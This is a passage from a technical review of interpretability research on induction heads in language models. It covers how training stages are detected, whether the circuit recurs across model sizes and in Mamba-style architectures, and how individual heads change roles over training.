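where nβ is a constant that sets the scale. The more tightly constrained the weights, the more the loss rises. In theory λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable anyway, but they have no theoretical explanation for this.

They tracked λ through the training of a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million weights. λ rose and fell with brief plateaus in between, which they used to divide training into stages. They then looked for what had changed in each stage.

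| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning rose |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different seed. This is good evidence that the curve reflects something real about training, especially as the calculation uses no information about attention heads. One stage remains unexplained, in which λ fell while the previous-token heads were strengthening. The fall means that the weights became less constrained as the model built part of a new circuit.

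The method can also reveal changes that average performance hides. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second, smaller transformer to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. In two of its later training stages, predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a decline that tests on typical inputs alone would have missed.

The plateaus, however, give a late warning. Hoogland and colleagues located them after smoothing the whole curve, so the position of each boundary depends partly on what happened afterwards, as well as on the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints. During a live run, a researcher could see that λ had stopped rising, but would have to wait to find out whether this was the end of a stage or only noise.

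A more specific sign appeared earlier, during the second stage. The heads that would become the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that the later heads' weights became better matched to the earlier heads' output. According to Hoogland and colleagues, this happened before the circuit had any measurable effect on the model's predictions or attention patterns. This fits the idea that the circuit's parts strengthen slowly before the jump. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had the finished model, but a researcher could in principle monitor every pair of heads for the same pattern.

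### Predicting when and predicting what

The timing formula predicts when the jump will happen, but it works only for an event that researchers already knew how to measure. Each date in the data comes from a curve of prefix-matching scores, and Olsson and colleagues designed that score after Elhage and colleagues had worked out what induction heads do. Researchers can't fit such a formula for an ability that nobody has identified, because they have no curve to take the dates from.

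The formula is still useful for planning. Since model size seems to make little difference, a developer could train a small model with the batch size, context length and text intended for a large one, and expect induction heads to form in both at about the same step. This would not work for abilities that small models never acquire, which are the ones for which advance notice would be most valuable.

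Predicting *what* will appear is harder, and the training text may be the best place to start. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could have counted repeated pairs in ordinary text, found that repeats are fairly reliable, and correctly predicted that a good language model would learn to use them. The count would not have revealed the mechanism, because a transformer can match an earlier token in more than one way, as the positional route in GPT-2 shows. Few abilities depend on a statistic this easy to count.

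The internal signals, by contrast, show that something is changing, and the participation ratio also shows in which heads, but researchers still have to work out what the change is for. Xu's participation ratio measurements also depended on knowing what to look for, because Xu took them at the second A of sequences built to test induction. The local learning coefficient needs only ordinary text. Hoogland and colleagues stress this as an advantage over measures that require understanding the mechanism in advance, and accept that researchers have to interpret a change after detecting it.

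Aoyama, Xu, Hoogland and their respective colleagues all analysed training runs whose outcomes they could already see. A stricter test would be to pause training before a jump, write down a prediction of which behaviour will appear and which heads will produce it, and then resume.

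## Is it the same circuit in larger models and other architectures?

Researchers have traced the induction circuit down to the weights only in very small transformers. Whether their account applies to a model with billions of weights, or to one with no attention heads at all, depends partly on what "the same circuit" means. It could mean any of three things:

- **The same behaviour:** after A B … A, the model makes B more probable, even when the tokens are random.
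- **The same algorithm:** the model gets there by the same steps. It joins information about A to B, and later uses the second A to look that information up.
- **The same arrangement of parts:** the same kinds of component carry out the steps, such as a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one.

Two models can behave alike but use different algorithms, as the positional route in GPT-2 shows. They can also implement the same algorithm with different components. The heads in a layer are interchangeable and start from random weights, so there is no reason to expect head 4 in one model to do the same job as head 4 in another.

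### From 13 million to 13 billion weights

The larger transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied ranged from four layers with 8 heads each to 40 layers with 40 heads each. All of them formed induction heads, and their in-context learning scores all rose to about 0.4 nats. The phase change also appeared in all of their loss curves. Before it, the loss fell faster in large models than in small ones, and afterwards it fell faster in small ones (measured against the logarithm of training tokens).

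The near-constant score is puzzling because larger models are better at almost everything else. Olsson and colleagues compared the last token, the 8,192nd, with various earlier ones, and the score still varied only slightly with model size, so the choice of positions doesn't explain the result. By some definitions of the score, the small models did slightly better.

Equal scores don't show that two models use the same mechanism, because the score measures only behaviour. Suppose the loss at token 50 is 4.0 nats in a small model and 2.4 in a large one. A further drop of 0.4 nats is a tenth of the small model's loss and a sixth of the large model's. The large model may also have learned in training some of what the small one has to copy from the context, so its 0.4 nats may come from different tokens. Olsson and colleagues don't claim to have explained why the scores are equal.

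Olsson and colleagues also argue from continuity. They ask where the mechanism would change between the smallest and largest models, and why none of their measurements show it. This is a fair challenge, but most of those measurements are of behaviour, which could stay the same even if the mechanism changed. They class this argument as an analogy and warn against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

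The circuit may become more complicated as models grow, judging by one head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model. The head, in layer 7 of 40, has a prefix-matching score of 0.85, so it reliably attends to the right token, but its copying score is only 0.20. It also attends to matching words across English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. If so, the circuit in this model has at least one more stage than the two-layer version.

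### What recurs across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tested models with up to 12 billion weights on four simple tasks and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. To find a circuit, they estimated how much performance would change if each connection between components carried activity from an altered prompt. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

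In the Pythia models, most induction heads formed soon after 2 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. This fits the timing formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts the same timing for all of these models because it has no term for model size and they share a batch size and context length. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned the tasks no sooner, and sometimes later.

The most detailed comparison uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues describe an algorithm with three steps:

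1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

An induction head would usually predict "and" after the second "John", which doesn't help in this task. Here the heads signal the repetition, so they are one component of a larger algorithm.

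For each step of the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues disabled the expected heads and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and for more than 70 per cent at the last step. The algorithm therefore recurs across a roughly 17-fold range of sizes, although other heads could still account for much of the effect at some steps.

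The arrangement of parts varies more. The 160-million-parameter model does the task without duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads help in Pythia but hurt performance in the model where researchers first traced this circuit. The number of components in a circuit also tends to grow with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

This evidence all comes from one family of models, trained on the same data, and from tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues think solutions may differ more between model sizes on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

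### A mixture-of-experts model

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion weights. Each layer has 64 MLPs, and each token passes through eight of them. The model's attention heads are ordinary, so the usual induction circuit can still form.

Xu found that the circuit does form, at least as far as attention patterns can show. At the first public checkpoint, after 20 billion training tokens, the two strongest induction heads gave the induction target 165 and 156 times as much attention as it would get if attention were spread evenly. At least 30 heads already attended strongly to the previous token. The finished model has four heads above Xu's threshold for induction, compared with three each in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, though not all four are the heads that performed induction at first. Because the circuit was already there at the first checkpoint, we can't tell from the data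 whether it formed abruptly.

The evidence that OLMoE has the same circuit is good but incomplete, because Xu's screen records where each head attends but doesn't show which previous-token heads feed into which induction heads.

### Recall without attention

State-space models are a harder test, because they have no standard attention. The best known are the Mamba models, which first appeared in 2023. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the context. A Mamba layer instead has a state *h* of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

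h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t, and y_t = C_tᵀ h_t.

Here x_t is the layer's input at position t and y_t is its output. Ā_t controls how much of the old state remains, B̄_t controls how the layer writes the new token into the state, and C_t controls how it reads from the state. Before each update, a short convolution mixes each position's vector with those of the previous few positions, usually three.

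Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a simplified one-layer Mamba solves associative recall. In this task the context lists pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, then repeats a key such as B, and the model has to give its value, 3. The convolution makes both the current token and the previous one available at each position. The layer then stores the current token under the address of the previous one:

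h_t = h_(t−1) + x_t x_(t−1)ᵀ.

To look something up, it multiplies the state by the current token's vector:

y_t = h_t x_t = Σ_τ x_τ (x_(τ−1) · x_t), summing over all positions τ up to t.

In the sequence A B C A, the state after the last token is BAᵀ + CBᵀ + ACᵀ. If the tokens' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying the state by A gives B.

This is the induction algorithm, because the layer compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. The convolution replaces the previous-token head, and the recurrent state does the retrieval. The main difference is the lack of a softmax to suppress weak matches, so every stored pair whose address overlaps slightly with A adds some noise to the answer.

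The overlaps are unavoidable when the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions. Koren and colleagues estimate the probability of correct recall as

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the state holds N numbers for each of the D dimensions of a token's vector, F is the number of pairs and V is the vocabulary size. With N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, the formula gives about 97 per cent for 16 pairs but only 44 per cent for 64. A fixed state of any design eventually runs out of room, because the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

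Koren and colleagues also trained such models and found that the combined effect of the learned weights closely matched the predicted circuit. The state looked like random numbers, but converting it back to a table of tokens revealed the stored pairs. A model recalled almost perfectly with a convolution of width two and failed completely without it. A full Mamba layer followed the same curve, but only after they adjusted a constant to fit. They reported the best of several training runs for each size, so the formula describes what a model can store rather than how reliably training finds the solution.

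### Several ways to the same answer

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared seven architectures on associative recall. They trained small models on lists of 32 key-value pairs, then corrupted the relevant key in the context so the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activity at one position in the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value recovers the answer, the first layer has already joined the key to the value, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the final query recovers the answer, the first layer has already completed the whole lookup.

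The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the widest model of each kind.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
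| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less compute than standard attention. It learns the same two-layer solution as a transformer, with a convolution replacing the previous-token head. Mamba and DeltaNet, both recurrent designs, complete the lookup within one layer. H3 and BaseConv, two earlier alternatives to attention, essentially never learn the task, and Hyena, which relies on long convolutions, learns it poorly. Hyena also has a short convolution, so being able to join neighbouring tokens isn't enough to learn the task well.

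Arora and colleagues first classed Mamba's solution as "direct retrieval" rather than induction. They then looked inside the layer and found that the short convolution moves information about the key before the recurrent state does the retrieval, so they concluded that Mamba does perform induction. The two labels don't conflict if we separate the algorithm from its implementation, because Mamba uses the same algorithm with its parts arranged differently.

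The circuits also differ in where they join the key and value. In nine of the ten Mamba models that performed reasonably well, the convolution carried the key's information past the value to the next key in the list. Koren and colleagues' circuit joins them at the value itself. The width of the convolution may explain the difference, since a convolution of width two at the next key can't reach back to the earlier key, while Arora and colleagues' standard width of four can.

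In both studies, Mamba couldn't learn associative recall without its convolution, but this dependence was specific to the task. Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which related items can be any distance apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which poorly suits a convolution of fixed width. When they removed the convolutions, the widest Mamba model still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 per cent, and restoring activity at the value now recovered most of the performance. The first layer was joining the items and the second was retrieving them, as in a transformer. Mamba can therefore learn more than one arrangement, depending on its components and the task.

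### Gather and aggregate heads in trained language models

These small models learned only artificial tasks. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) examined trained language models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found a similar division of labour. A "gather head" collects information from the tokens of a segment, such as one answer to a multiple-choice question, into the segment's last token. An "aggregate head" in a later layer then attends to these summaries and retrieves the relevant one. A Mamba layer has no attention heads, but it can be written as a set of mixing patterns over earlier positions, and Bick and colleagues treat each pattern as a head.

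In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer, performance on some tasks depended heavily on one gather head and one aggregate head. Bick and colleagues removed the model's later layers and kept only these two heads in the last two remaining layers. The reduced model scored 66 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing either head lowered this to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, but hardly changed scores on tests that don't require choosing a letter. In the full model, the same heads helped look up entries in a dictionary given in the prompt. With 20 entries, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6 per cent to 76, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62.

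Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model, also had gather and aggregate heads, but its patterns were smoother and often spread onto neighbouring tokens. Its reduced version needed four aggregate heads to reach 86 per cent of the full model's MMLU score, whereas Llama's needed one to reach 98 per cent. Llamba-8B, another Mamba model, had its heads in the same two layers as Llama, but this is weaker evidence that the designs converge because its developers trained it to imitate Llama layer by layer.

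Models that mix Mamba and attention layers show that aggregation is the harder step without attention. Zamba2-7B has mostly Mamba layers and a few attention layers. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating, its MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, although they left every Mamba layer intact. They also took a Mamba copy of Llama that scored 33 per cent and put back the original attention layers one at a time. Most replacements had no effect or lowered the score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50 per cent. Restoring a single aggregate head in that layer raised it to 44 per cent.

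The gather-and-aggregate mechanism resembles the induction circuit, though it is safer to call it a related algorithm than the same one. A gather head moves information forward to a later token, as a previous-token head does, and an aggregate head retrieves it. But an induction head finds its target by matching a repeated token, while an aggregate head has to find the summary of the correct answer when the model is answering an exam question, and no exact match can identify that.

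Bick and colleagues also dispute the contrast that Arora and colleagues originally drew between transformers and state-space models, and suggest that shallow models trained on artificial tasks may learn mechanisms that real language models don't use. Mamba's two-layer solution to the second task partly reconciles the two views, because it shows that even a small Mamba model can divide the work between layers when a task involves more than adjacent pairs.

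### When the information arrives too late

Limited memory, the usual explanation for poor recall in state-space models, can't be the only one. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion weights, a name to look up before showing them a phone book. The models then needed to store only one number, yet their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew longer. Adding a word that marked the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

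The problem arises in the gate, a learned quantity that controls how strongly each token changes the state. The gate in each layer depends only on the token's vector as it enters that layer, so it can favour the right entry only if earlier layers have already identified that entry as relevant. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect this information. It was present in the token's vector after one or two layers when the marker was included, but took nearly ten layers to build up without it. The gates began to reflect it several layers after that, when the token had already passed through many of the layers that matter most for storing the number.

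To test this causally, they copied the gate values for the ten digits of the number from a run with the marker into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to its level with the marker, and the reverse swap lowered it just as much.

A transformer keeps every earlier token available and can select among them when it needs an answer, while a Mamba layer has to set how strongly it stores each token as the token arrives. The two can perform the same lookup on a short list and still fail in different circumstances, so someone who knew only their shared algorithm would not predict Mamba's mistakes.

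### Does the ability arrive suddenly everywhere?

There is much less evidence on timing outside standard transformers. Koren, Bick and Yarden, each with colleagues, analysed models that were already trained, so their results don't show how the mechanisms developed. The theory of interdependent parts doesn't settle whether they developed suddenly either, because a jump is still possible when the previous-token step is easy to learn, as it may be with a convolution.

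Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, tracked one-layer models as they trained on associative recall. Hyena's accuracy rose smoothly as its loss fell, until it solved the task. The attention model had a sudden bump in its loss like the one that accompanies induction heads in language models, but its accuracy hardly changed.

So a model can have a jump or learn recall without doing the other. A bump in the loss is a reason to look for an induction circuit, but it doesn't show that one has formed.

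### Finding the circuit in an unfamiliar model

Across transformers, including OLMoE, the circuit is recognisable at all three levels if "the same parts" means the same kinds of head, not the same number or position. In Mamba and Based, the algorithm is recognisable, with one part joining neighbouring information and another retrieving it. In the larger state-space models, only the general two-step form is clear. The largest models in these comparisons have 13 billion weights, so the claim is still an extrapolation for the biggest current models.

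An investigator could first test a new model's behaviour by feeding it a random sequence twice and checking whether its predictions improve on the second pass. If they don't, the model may lack the circuit, or the sequence may exceed its memory. Shortening the sequence would help distinguish the two, as would marking the relevant item, as Yarden and colleagues did, to see whether the model fails to identify what it should store.

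If the model has attention heads, the next step is to score each one for induction and choose a threshold. Xu estimated the noise in these scores for Pythia 1B by scoring heads on randomly chosen targets instead of the induction target. In the fully trained model, 99 per cent of the random-target scores were below about 2 times the baseline, and 33 of the 128 heads exceeded that level on the induction target. Only three passed the stricter threshold of 50. A single high score can also be misleading. One head scored 482 on a random target, while the highest score on the induction target was 182. This can happen when a head attends mostly to one position and the random draw picks that position.

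Xu also recommends scoring each head directly for induction instead of labelling it by its main function. In a model where most heads are attention sinks, a search by main function would rank the sinks ahead of the heads that perform induction.

Attention scores aren't available for every architecture, but Arora and colleagues' method works on any model whose internal activity can be overwritten. The investigator corrupts the first A, then restores the original activity at one position and layer at a time to trace where the information about A goes. Repeating this inside the layer where the information moves can identify the part responsible, which is how they found the role of Mamba's convolution. A search limited to previous-token heads would have missed the algorithm in Mamba. Finally, the investigator disables the suspected parts and compares the damage with that from disabling random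 parts in the same layers.

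## What survives the jump, and do the same heads keep doing the work?

Just before the phase change, a language model predicts mainly from how common each token is and which tokens usually follow which. Barez and colleagues note that at this stage, an earlier A B doesn't help the model when A comes up again. An investigator who studied the model at this point might conclude that it can't use repeated text, which would be false within a few thousand steps. Their account of how it predicts common word pairs would still largely hold at the end of training. Their list of the jobs done by its attention heads would be partly wrong after the jump and would keep going out of date long afterwards.

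### Word-pair predictions

The best evidence on word pairs comes from Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They looked for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions, which use only the current token, with almost all the model's other weights set to zero. Their method leaves the weights as they are and learns a number between 0 and 1 for each, which says whether to keep it. It minimizes

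mismatch with the bigram probabilities + λ × (share of weights kept),

so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the weights (leaving out the embeddings) were enough. The subnetwork's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a pure bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full network.

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints. They estimate that the best subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training, step 143,000. Step 4,000 is about 8.4 billion tokens into training, well after induction heads appear in Pythia models. The subnetwork's word-pair predictions therefore kept improving through the phase change, even though the full model's predictions had already moved away from bigrams. By the end of training, the same accuracy takes more weights than it did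 at step 4,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses the original weights for subtler predictions.

The fully trained model still depends on the bigram subnetwork. When Chang and Bergen removed it, the model produced text that just repeated one common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

The search is weaker evidence than the removal, because it can also find a rough bigram subnetwork in an untrained model. It places most of that subnetwork in the first MLP, as it does in trained models, so the location may partly reflect the method. Because Chang and Bergen ran a new search at each checkpoint, their results show that the computation persists, but not that the same weights perform it throughout.

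### Heads that changed jobs

Attention heads are less stable. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examined the two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. The researchers compared step 8,500, just before the induction heads formed, with the last checkpoint at step 50,000. To find out what a head did, they replaced its output with its average and looked at the 1,000 predictions that worsened most.

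At step 8,500, many heads helped predict multigrams, Wang and colleagues' term for common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Several of these heads later did something else.

| Head | Role at step 8,500 | Role at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 0 | Attending to spaces; predicting "ago" after "years" | Common phrases, but "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago" |
| First layer, head 7 | Completing words such as "Fitzgerald"; "more … than" | Helping to close brackets and quotation marks |
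| Second layer, head 0 | No apparent role in predicting "ago" | "Years ago", numbers and prices |
| Second layer, heads 6 and 7 | Simple multigrams | Induction |

Before the jump, the investigator would have correctly labelled the future induction heads as phrase heads. After those heads changed, the model could still complete the phrases. For example, it still predicted "ago" after "years", but used a different head in a different layer.

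Some first-layer heads stopped handling simple phrases and began supporting heads in the second layer, including one that closes brackets. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the output of the first-layer multigram heads only where it entered this bracket-closing head, the model became worse at closing nested brackets. The effect first appeared at about the point in training when they expected the heads to change roles. The weights of the two groups also became better matched during the stage when the induction heads formed. So in this model at least one other two-layer circuit developed alongside induction, as Olsson and colleagues had suspected might happen. The experiment doesn't measure how much that circuit adds to the in-context learning score.

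One of the two induction heads formed several thousand steps before the other, and the later one came to specialize in punctuation and code. These details come from a single small model, and only some of the analysis was repeated with other random seeds.

### A trend that reversed

A correct finding about behaviour can also stop holding after the jump. Psychologists of language use a model's surprisal at a word, which is its loss on that word, to predict how long people spend reading it. Early in training, surprisal predicts reading times better as the model's loss falls. After a certain point, the loss keeps falling, but the predictions stop improving or get worse.

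Earlier researchers had placed this turning point at about 2 billion training tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, argue that the number is a coincidence and that the turning point tracks the phase change. They trained small models with different batch sizes, which changes the token count at which the phase change occurs. In three of four collections of reading times, the point where the models fit the data best moved with it.

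The cause of the decline is less clear. Aoyama and Wilcox disabled heads one at a time in five models and checked whether the fit improved more when the head was better at induction or at tracking grammatical links between words. None of the 200 correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When they penalized attention to grammatically related words during training, the final fit usually improved, while penalizing induction gave mixed results. The fit also began to decline in a one-layer model, which can't form the usual induction circuit. Induction heads are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although something that happens at around the same time probably is.

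The early measurements were accurate, but extrapolating from them failed because the trend did not continue past the jump. No description of the early model's parts would have let researchers predict this.

### The first induction heads and the last

Xu tested whether the set of induction heads stays the same once the induction circuit has formed in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test scored every head at each checkpoint, instead of choosing the induction heads of the finished model and tracing them back. As before, a head counted as an induction head if it gave the induction target at least 50 times the baseline attention.

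To compare the first set of induction heads with the final one, Xu used the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (heads in both A and B) / (heads in A or B or both).

The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Pythia had five induction heads when the circuit first appeared in the data, at about 6 billion tokens, and three at the end of training. Two heads were in both sets and six were in at least one, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. It was also 0.33 in OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE. With other thresholds, from 30 to 100 times the baseline, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

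An index of 0.33 is low for a circuit that supposedly persists, but much higher than chance. If the two sets in Pythia had been random draws from its 128 heads, they would have shared 0.12 heads on average instead of two.

The heads that left were not all marginal. The table gives examples, showing each head's attention to the induction target as a multiple of the baseline.

| Model | Head | When the circuit first appeared | End of training |
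|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4H4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | L5H7 | 164 | About 50 |
| Pythia 1B | L7H0 | Not an induction head | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | L12H8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE | L7H15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | L6H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | L9H8 | 25 | 165 |

The two strongest induction heads in OLMoE's first public checkpoint had almost completely stopped attending to the induction target by the end of training. L9H8, which was below the threshold at first, became as strong as they had been. When a function persists but different heads carry it out, the change is called turnover.

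OLMo is less clear. Its index of 0.33 is consistent with one early head later joined by two others, and Xu describes OLMo as gaining heads without losing any. But three heads had passed the threshold by 23 billion tokens, and the final three did not all pass it until the last checkpoint, so at least one other head must have passed it and later dropped back.

Xu could identify two-thirds of the final induction heads, or the nearest equivalent, after 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. Someone studying a checkpoint from that stage would find most of the heads that matter later, along with several that don't last, and would have no obvious way to tell the two groups apart.

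Attention sinks form later and also behave differently. Between their first appearance and the end of training, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Xu found no head that became a sink and later stopped being one.

### Do the faded heads still matter?

A head can stop attending to the induction target and still contribute to induction in some other way. Xu tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero and measuring accuracy on the random A B … A sequences. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with a dash where Xu gives no figure.

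| Model | Heads removed | At formation | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Three early induction heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | The final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | All the early induction heads that faded | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | L10H2, which became a sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | L6H1, which became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | Heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
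| OLMoE | L3H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | – | −3.2 |

In Pythia, all three faded heads became attention sinks. Removing them caused a 10.2-point drop when the circuit was new, but by the end it made no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, the outcome depended on what the head turned into. L10H2 became a sink and stopped mattering. L6H1 became a duplicate-token head, which attends from the current token to its earlier copy, and removing it still caused a 3.1-point drop, 5.5 standard deviations worse than the average for random heads. Both heads are in the same model, so differences in architecture or training data can't explain the contrast.

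Xu argues that L6H1 changed roles within the induction circuit, since finding the earlier A is a step in working out what followed it. L3H15 supports this because it never attended to the induction target above the baseline, yet removing it did as much damage as removing L6H1. A search for induction heads would have missed both heads.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the standard two-head circuit, no head needs to attend to the earlier A. Redwood's tests on a small model found that heads attending to earlier copies of a token changed the induction heads' input. But Xu's ablations show only that the duplicate-token heads matter in OLMoE, not which later heads use their output.

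There are other reasons for caution. Xu had one training run of each model and at most ten checkpoints per run, so different heads might fade in another run. Induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE. By the end of training, the models got only 4 to 5 per cent of the test sequences right even with every head intact, so a few more or fewer correct answers can change the result. Xu therefore compared each result with four to eight random removals.

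The low accuracy also makes the effect sizes hard to compare. In OLMoE, removing the faded heads lowered accuracy by 4.0 points and removing the late recruits lowered it by 4.3, and each drop is close to the largest possible. Both groups seem necessary, but these figures can't show which contributes more.

Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable and only the heads change. The accuracy figures don't fully support the claim that the ability is stable. If removing some heads at formation lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, the intact model must have scored at least that much, so accuracy on this test had fallen by half or more by the end of training. This is possibly because a well-trained model gives less weight to a single repetition among random tokens, which is rare in real text. The strong attention scores at the end show that the mechanism persists, but they don't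 show that it affects the model's output as much as before.

### When the algorithm outlasts its heads

Tigges and colleagues found similar turnover in Pythia models, including on the sentence about John and Mary. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began to work as a name mover, copying "Mary" to the output, after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head specialized in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as a head six layers later was acquiring it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

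Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out its steps in the finished 160-million-weight model, then went back through earlier checkpoints of this and larger models. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that performed each step and measured what share of the effect those heads accounted for. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly steady and didn't change sharply when individual heads dropped out.

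This is good evidence that a description of the algorithm can outlast a list of the heads that carry it out. But the expected heads sometimes accounted for little more than half the effect, so another mechanism could have developed undetected in the rest. Tigges and colleagues also worked backwards from the finished model, whereas someone who had analysed an early checkpoint wouldn't know which description would last. They can't say how one head comes to replace another, but suggest that models may compensate automatically when a component weakens, a possibility they leave for later research.

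The rate of turnover varies between models. Tigges and colleagues found that the set of components in a circuit generally changed less in larger models, though large changes could still happen late in training. Chen and colleagues, however, saw no turnover in their smallest model, which has 14 million weights. Its induction heads kept their function throughout, even when changes to the training data made them stronger or weaker. Chen and colleagues call these observations preliminary, and their experiments focused on the period when the heads were forming. Xu's comparisons span hundreds of billions of tokens, which gives heads much more time to change.

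Other kinds of head also change roles. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed the heads that OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, uses to recall facts. Heads with general roles stayed fairly consistent with the finished model, while heads specialized for particular answers often moved to more general roles. Heads commonly switched roles in the early and late layers, and did so less in the middle layers.

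The training method can also preserve heads. Some developers start with a shallow model and deepen it during training by copying its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that early rounds of layer copying disrupted prefix matching only briefly. Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished 3-billion-parameter models were copies of early induction heads that had trained further. An investigator could trace these heads back to the originals, but not by looking for the same layer and head number.

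### When the heads outlast their algorithm

The function survives in all of these models, but not in some small models trained on artificial data. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) returned to the handwritten-character task of Chan and colleagues, which a network can solve either by looking up labels in the context or by memorizing them. They again used contexts with new, arbitrary labels to tell which the network was doing.

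The original experiments stopped at 500,000 steps, while the ability to use the context was still improving. Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million steps. The ability peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. It faded in both shallow and deep networks, and when the researchers replaced the images with vectors from a language model's vocabulary. Having more kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The training loss would not have revealed the change, because memorized labels work just as well on the training data.

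The ability that fades here is learning labels from examples, a form of few-shot learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the cause in a two-layer attention-only network. Each context had two labelled characters, followed by one of them without its label. They tested the network by swapping the two labels. Suppose X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25, but the context now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When given X without its label, the network answers 25 if it uses the labels in the context and 24 if it uses those it memorized in training.

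At first the network relied on the context. Later it relied on the label it had learned for each character, but it gave that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the context. When the right label was missing, it did little better than chance.

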